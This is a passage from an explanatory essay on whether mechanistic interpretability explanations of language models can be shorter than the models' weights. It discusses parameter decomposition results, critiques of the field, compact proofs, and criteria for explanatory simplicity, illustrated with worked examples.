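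The second method included the adversarial search while choosing the parts, and it kept 150. The search could then reduce the probability only to 0.443. The two pathways from the small set are also the strongest in the large set. The remaining parts seem to do things such as suppressing other predictions, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all of them.

Naming a part takes 14 bits and giving its position takes 2, so the six parts take 96 bits and the 150 take 2,400. The shorter description is easy to read and predicts the right word, but it is wrong about which parts of the network matter. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects most published methods that find circuits by switching components off, because few of them test adversarial combinations.

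The larger set for "The prince lost" had 160 parts, and 95 of them were also among the 150 for the princess prompt, at the same positions. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six parts found for the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the male pronoun is the default and that the network needs extra parts to override it.

In the second example, the model predicts ">" after the text "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. The larger set had 158 parts and the smaller one had 14. In the larger set, layer 1 passes information about the opening bracket to the current token, which helps layer 2 look for an opening delimiter. Removing layer 1's attention output parts at that token from the full model lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. But when the researchers removed them from the 158-part set with everything else switched off, the probability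 stayed at almost 1, so this simpler test would have suggested that layer 1 wasn't needed.

### Editing one part by hand

If a part has a clear role, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on other colons. They replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. Given the decomposition, specifying this edit takes about 46 bits: 14 for the part, 16 for the token and 16 for the strength.

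The edit worked but had some side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. The researchers say they picked the task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, so the result shows that such an edit is possible but doesn't show how often one would succeed.

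### Grouping parts by description length

A mechanism may need several rank-one parts in different matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group parts by minimising

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ),

where k is the number of groups, rᵢ is the number of parts in group i, and sᵢ is the number of tokens at which at least one of those parts is important. The first term is the cost of naming a group to a reader who has the full list. The second represents the cost of sending the matrices themselves to a reader who wants to understand just one input. The number α sets the balance between the two. The formula leaves out the one-time cost of the list, which becomes negligible with enough data.

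Suppose there are 10,000 groups, α is 1, and two single parts are each important at 1,000 tokens. Listing them separately gives a description length of 2,000 × (13.3 + 1), or about 28,600. If they are important together at 900 of those tokens, the merged group is needed at only 1,100 tokens and the length falls to 1,100 × (13.3 + 2), or about 16,800. If they are important together at only 50 tokens, merging raises the length to about 29,800, so it is better to keep them separate.

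The result depends heavily on α. In this model, an attention part has 1,536 numbers, which take 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. If α were that large, merging two parts would shorten the description only if they coincided more than 99.97% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analysis, because most parts were interpretable on their own. Their method also groups only parts that are important at the same token, so it could miss a mechanism like the marker-copying circuit, where the query and the key act at different tokens.

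### Counting the numbers in the parts

A rank-one part of a d by d matrix takes 2d numbers, d for each of its two directions, so C parts take 2dC numbers. The matrix itself takes d², so the list of parts is longer than the matrix once C exceeds d/2. The limit is 384 parts for this model's attention matrices, which are 768 by 768, and 614 for its MLP matrices, which are 768 by 3,072.

Every matrix started with more parts than this. All 38,912 parts together contain 121 million numbers, 4.3 times as many as the 28.3 million weights they decompose.

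Most of the parts fall out of use, so a shorter list may be enough. Its length depends on how many of the remaining parts belong to MLPs, since those take 3,840 numbers each and attention parts only 1,536. Bushnaq and colleagues give this breakdown for layer 1, which has 386 attention parts. For the other layers, the totals and the initial number of parts per matrix set limits:

| Layer | Weights | Parts in use | Numbers in those parts |
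|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 million | 3,709 | 7.2 to 14.2 million |
| 1 | 7.1 million | 848 | 2.4 million |
| 2 | 7.1 million | 1,943 | 3.0 to 7.5 million |
| 3 | 7.1 million | 3,472 | 6.3 to 13.3 million |
| Total | 28.3 million | 9,972 | 18.8 to 37.4 million |

The parts in use therefore take between 0.7 and 1.3 times as many numbers as the weights. If the other layers had the same mix as layer 1, the total would be 27.8 million numbers, almost exactly the number of weights. Layer 1's description is about a third as long as its weights, but layer 0's is longer than its weights even in the best case.

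This list does not reproduce the original matrices. The 15 parts in use in layer 1's query matrix add up to a matrix of rank at most 15, while the original can have rank up to 768. The rest of the original is in the unused parts and in Δ, which has as many entries as the weights. An exact description would have to include these too, which would probably make it longer than the weights. The loss of 2.72 in the earlier table is for all 38,912 parts, not just those in use. A description of the whole model would also have to include the 38.6 million embedding weights, which VPD did not decompose.

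The description for a single input is much shorter. The 205 parts that matter at an average token contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, or 1% to 3% of the decomposed weights. Naming those parts takes about 2,900 bits if the reader already has the list of parts.

Someone also has to determine which parts matter on a given input. VPD predicts this with a separate transformer, whose published dimensions imply about 539 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices being decomposed. The original model runs without this importance network, and importances on a new input could be measured in other ways, but the list of parts doesn't include a short rule for when each one matters. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label each of 10,000 parts in up to eight words. At 50 characters each, the labels take about 4 million bits, less than 1% of the size of the decomposed weights at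 16 bits per weight, but they are too imprecise to replace the importance network.

### Short weights and short computations

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and no reason to think that rank and frequency of use are the best substitutes.

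The nonlinear functions in the MLPs are the main difficulty. If one part contributes 3 to the sum in a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, but the parts on their own would produce 3 and 0. Describing the two parts separately therefore does not describe what they do together, and dozens of parts may feed into the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary results suggesting that the interactions between parts are simpler than they could be, but they consider this evidence far from definitive.

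The diagrams of the pronoun and bracket examples leave these interactions out. Each connection is a single number for how strongly one part influences another on that prompt. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram without the model itself.

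## Whether an explanation must be shorter than the weights

Descriptions of a whole language model tend to be about as long as its weights or longer, while diagrams that people can read leave out most of the model. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, treats this trade-off as inherent and recommends putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability.

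### The terabyte argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Researchers want a highly detailed description of a huge model, but they also want it to be short enough for a person to grasp, ideally within short-term memory.
2. A model's distinctive capabilities reside in its weights, which take up terabytes in today's advanced models.
3. An explanation of less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph, seems unlikely to convey the behaviour that those terabytes produce.
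4. If it could, someone could probably simplify the model itself and make it orders of magnitude more efficient, so nobody would have needed such a complex system in the first place.

The second step overstates how much there is to describe, because much of a weight file is unneeded precision. AI Frontiers itself mentions that models often behave much the same after someone removes entire layers, which suggests that the weights are also redundant. But the third step doesn't need the full file size. Even the earlier minimum of 250 gigabytes, for a trillion-weight model full of random facts, is 250 million kilobytes.

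An explanation can be shorter than the weights and still be too long to grasp. An explanation of one gigabyte would be 2,000 times shorter than two terabytes of weights, but someone who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need over five years to read it. The argument relies on the stricter requirement, that an explanation be short enough to grasp, and its first step is its weakest. People use encyclopaedias and large programs by looking up the part they need, and nobody keeps the whole thing in short-term memory.

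The fourth step is right about explanations that are complete and can run on a computer. Nine characters of code can replace the 226,688 weights of the transformer that adds modulo 113. The explanation is still valid even though nobody needed that network to do addition, because training a large network may be a good way to find a rule that nobody knows in advance. An explanation such as "this head copies names" can't replace the weights, because it leaves out the numbers that do the copying. The fourth step therefore doesn't rule out short explanations that are incomplete.

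To support the argument, AI Frontiers quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who was asked in 2018 about explaining why a network sees a pedestrian in an image. He answered that if there were simple rules for this, people would have solved the problem ages ago. His answer is about rules for every image, but the question was about one decision, which can have a short description even if the whole network does not.

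### Edge cases

Someone could accept all this and still want short explanations that are useful but incomplete. AI Frontiers objects that compression discards the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and many of the risks arise. It cites New York University psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that looking for explanations leads learners towards general patterns and may make them overlook exceptions.

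Exceptions can take up most of a description. Suppose a rule of 1,000 bits correctly predicts 99% of a model's decisions on a million yes-or-no questions. Identifying the 10,000 exceptions takes about 81,000 more bits, so the rule covers 99% of the behaviour in just over 1% of the full description. The rule alone is enough for many purposes, but a safety auditor may care mainly about the exceptions.

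AI Frontiers instead recommends representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses traits such as honesty. This approach also gives an incomplete account of the network. AI Frontiers compares it to the work of meteorologists, who predict the weather without tracing every molecule. If such a partial account is useful, then an explanation doesn't have to be complete to be useful, and the objection must be to starting from small parts.

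The evidence for that objection is the field's track record. A 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to find a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. These are reasons to doubt particular methods, but they don't show that starting from small parts always fails. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the level of explanation as a hypothesis to test separately for each phenomenon.

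### An engine instead of a blueprint

Before the commentary appeared, Lucius Bushnaq had argued on the online forum LessWrong that it was too early to worry about the trade-off between completeness and length. He compared his understanding of GPT-4 to a 17th-century scholar's understanding of a Toyota Corolla. The scholar has no idea how the car could move, and needs to learn the principle of the combustion engine before seeing a list of every plate and cable. For language models, Bushnaq ultimately wants a sketch of Python code that could talk and that he could write himself, without any training.

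This avoids the terabyte argument because principles can be short even if the blueprint is long. But language models may have no such principles. One commenter replying to Bushnaq doubts that they have key internal gears, or that any Python sketch would be illuminating. The commenter guesses that something close to what Bushnaq wants exists but would be disappointing, and that an illuminating account might exist but be tremendously complex. Another commenter suspects that every transformer is mostly a vast pile of heuristics, except on tasks with a simple algorithm, such as modular arithmetic.

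Participants in the discussion considered testing this on TinyStories, a set of small models that write children's stories. One participant guessed that converting such a model into code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled program. One of the TinyStories models has 21 million weights, which take up 42 megabytes at 16 bits each, so the code could easily be longer than the weights. Nobody in the discussion had tried the conversion.

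A more modest goal would be to learn enough to build a machine that talks in a simplified, artificial language. One commenter said this might be satisfying, because GPT-4's full ability seems to have too much structure to build from first principles.

Even if the principles exist, they would answer only some questions. Someone who knows how combustion engines work can explain how a Corolla can move, but not whether the brakes on a particular Corolla will fail.

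### The trace as the length to beat

In another reply to Bushnaq, a commenter argues that the baseline for length should be the network's execution trace on every item of its training data, not the list of weights. The commenter appears to be on the team behind *Compact Proofs*, since they describe that paper's results as what "we found".

The comment extends the car analogy. Suppose the scholar accepts that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal and that petrol ignites and expands. A frame-by-frame account of the moving car would eventually convince the scholar that such motion is possible, and the only remaining task would be to hold the whole account in mind at once. In a neural network, floating-point operations correspond to the spark and the petrol. The trace of those operations is therefore already an explanation, and understanding comes from compressing it.

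Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, took a similar position in an interview with Filan (2025) on episode 40 of the AXRP podcast. He described mechanistic interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, with the baseline being to run the network on every data point and write down all the operations. According to slides on his website, *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, "I ran the model" is a perfectly faithful explanation but too long to be useful for many applications.

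This baseline is enormous for large models. A network with a trillion weights that uses each of them once per token performs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. Storing the results at 16 bits each takes 4 terabytes, twice as much as the weights. Over 5 trillion training tokens, the trace would be 10 trillion times as long as the weights, so an explanation as long as the weights would be a great success by this standard.

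Such an explanation would still be far too long to read, so this reply doesn't satisfy those who want something a person can grasp. The reply also needs a measure other than storage, because the weights already compress the trace. Gross and colleagues use the amount of computation needed to check a proof.

Gross told Filan about a project that shows what it would take to shorten the trace. It uses crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of all layers together. Replacing each data point with its list of active features saves little work if one still has to run every data point through the network to bound the errors. The replacement helps only if the features interact simply enough that one can run each feature through the network separately and combine the results. With a million features and 5 trillion tokens, this would require 5 million times fewer runs, not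 counting the work of combining the results.

A proof also lets people assess an explanation that is too long to remember. If an AI system wrote the explanation, people would not know how far to trust it. Gross gave the example of OpenAI's project in which one language model labelled the neurons of another. If the system had to prove a bound on the model's performance instead, people could judge how well the system understood the model by the proof's length and the bound's tightness, without reading the whole proof.

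### Auditing one behaviour

Someone who wants to know whether a model deceives its users may not need to understand how it writes poetry. If the relevant mechanism used one millionth of a two-terabyte model, its weights would take up 2 megabytes, about the size of four novels. A description of those weights could be even shorter, like Gao and colleagues' 600-bit description of the circuit that closes strings.

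A fraction as small as a millionth is optimistic for ordinary models. In GPT-2 small, the 26 attention heads used to predict which of two names comes next contain 4% of the model's weights, and the faithfulness test also left the MLPs and embeddings in place.

Finding one mechanism for deception also doesn't show that the model has no others, since it could have backups like those Wang and colleagues found. Detecting a known mechanism may need only a short description, but showing that nothing else in the model is dangerous requires a description of the whole model. Bushnaq calls the idea of describing every part to make sure that all of them look safe "enumerative safety".

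### What makes one explanation better than another

The replies so far treat length as a practical problem, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat compression as part of what it means to understand something. On their account, people understand a series of observations if they have an explanation that condenses it and lets them reproduce the data or predict more. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. They add that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original, so an explanation must compress the data in a way that helps people understand it.

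The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* lists "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The paper was partly a response to a case in which two research groups analysed the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both seemed valid.

They distinguish three measures of simplicity, which is one of these virtues. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length given some background theory, and complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. A matrix of 10,000 unrelated weights is one entity and takes 160,000 bits, while two vectors of 100 numbers are two entities and take 3,200 bits. If a pseudorandom generator produced the matrix, its Kolmogorov complexity would be low despite those 160,000 bits.

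Several other virtues concern how well an explanation fits the data:

- **Accuracy** is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was built on.
- **Fruitfulness** is the probability it gives to new data. A lookup table of the training data can have perfect accuracy and no fruitfulness.
- **Co-explanation** measures how much better the explanation accounts for observations together than separately. Suppose it predicts that ten outputs always agree but may be either all TRUE or all FALSE. Each output has a probability of ½, but the ten together also have a probability of ½ instead of 1/1024, so the co-explanation is 9 bits.

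An explanation is also better if it is hard to vary. With E for the explanation and k for a measure of its complexity, this means that no small edit increases

log Acc(E) − k(E).

If k is the length in bits and the logarithm has base 2, this quantity is the negative of the two-part description length from the MDL principle. If an error adds 12 bits to the description length, correcting it with a 20-bit exception would lower the quantity by 8, so the exception is not worth adding.

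These definitions rank explanations only against each other, not against the network's weights, so the best available explanation could still be longer than the weights.

### Explanatory optimism

Whether people can explain a trained network at all is a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism and argue that mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version, limited to most of the important behaviour and to knowledge up to some level of complexity.

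AI Frontiers questions this assumption by comparing models to people, who often can't explain their own decisions. A driver may not know why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many subconscious factors played a part. But researchers can examine and change every activation in a network, which a driver can't do with their own neurons. The comparison is therefore better evidence against asking a model to explain itself than against analysing it from outside.

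The circuit research supports neither side completely. The modular addition transformer fits the optimistic view, since people can follow its algorithm. The list of heuristics that Llama uses for addition takes about 17.5 kilobytes by the rough count given earlier, and people could understand every entry without being able to keep the whole list in mind.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. People start with different concepts, and some need a guarantee about the model while others only want to steer it. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. At the highest precision, an explanation would have to include a lot of noise.

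### The parsimony criterion

Gauderis and colleagues include this dependence on the interpreter in their formal account, where the goal is to find the least complex explanation within a permitted error. Their compositional interpretability requires an explanation of each part of a network and of how the parts fit together. Someone must be able to reconstruct what each part computes from its explanation, within the permitted error. This requirement excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part but don't specify what any particular part does.

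They divide the total description length into two terms:

L = L_rep + L_int.

Representation complexity, L_rep, is the length of the parts and the wiring between them. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the length of the account that relates the parts to concepts a person understands. Rewriting a network in a shorter form, without changing what it computes, lowers the first term but may raise the second. According to the parsimony criterion, the new form gives an explanation at least as concise in total if and only if

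decrease in L_rep ≥ increase in L_int.

Suppose there are two ways to rewrite a component that takes 10,000 bits to represent and 2,000 to interpret:

| Version | Representation (bits) | Interpretation (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Several simple parts | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| One densely packed part | 3,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

The packed version has the shortest representation, but only the version with several simple parts meets the criterion.

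In practice, only the first term is easy to calculate. Gauderis and colleagues concede that interpretation complexity is subjective and depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and computing capacity. They suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to forms people are likely to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks all forms in the same order as their interpretation complexity, a shorter form is never harder to interpret, so it always meets the criterion. The difficult part is finding such a code, which requires knowing what people find easy to understand.

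They also say that if the parts of a model have no simpler interpretation, the lack of a successful rewriting will show it. But a failed search does not prove that no simpler interpretation exists, just as failing to find a shorter program for a string does not establish the string's Kolmogorov complexity.

The wiring could also become too long. Gauderis and colleagues expect its length to grow only polynomially, because of a theorem about functions built from many small functions of a few variables each, a class that includes every efficiently computable function. The theorem makes it plausible that a decomposition with polynomial growth exists, but the resulting diagram could still be longer than the weights.

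### Short programs that are hard to read

A small example shows that the shortest correct description can be harder to understand than a longer one. This Python expression gives the number of days in month m of a non-leap year:

`62648012>>m*2&3|28`

It has 18 characters, or 144 bits, and is right for all twelve months. Few people could work out from it how long June is without doing the arithmetic. The following expression gives the same answers:

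`28 if m == 2 else 30 if m in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31`

This expression has 50 characters, or 400 bits, and someone with little programming experience can read it. It also has a separate part for each length of month. If June gained a day, one would delete the 6 from the list, whereas in the shorter expression one would have to add 4,096 to the large number.

The shorter expression stores two bits for each month, which give the number of days beyond 28. A comment could explain this: "Each month has two bits, which hold its days beyond 28." With this comment, the total is 584 bits, which is longer than the readable version. The representation became 256 bits shorter, but the interpretation became 440 bits longer, so the change fails the parsimony criterion. A programmer who often works with packed data might not need the comment, and the change would then pass.

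A third version, `28+(m+m//8)%2+2%m+1//m*2`, has 24 characters. The term `(m+m//8)%2` uses a real pattern in the calendar, in which months of 31 days alternate with shorter ones and the alternation starts again in August. The last two terms add two days to every month except February. This version is slightly longer than the packed number, but it is more informative because it uses the calendar's pattern.

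However, shorter descriptions are often easier to understand. The formula (a+b)%113 is both shorter and clearer than a table of 12,769 answers. It describes the table using modular addition, a concept readers already have, while packing the table into a single number only stores it in less space. Description length alone can't distinguish these two ways of shortening the table. Gauderis and colleagues note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity, which is a poor model of a human reader. They point to epiplexity, a recent proposal for measuring how much structure an observer with limited computing capacity can extract.

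Networks can have the same problem as the packed number. Musat's looped transformers store a compressed program in the positions of their weights and would be very hard to read. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's functions are readable, but they are longer than the weights they describe.
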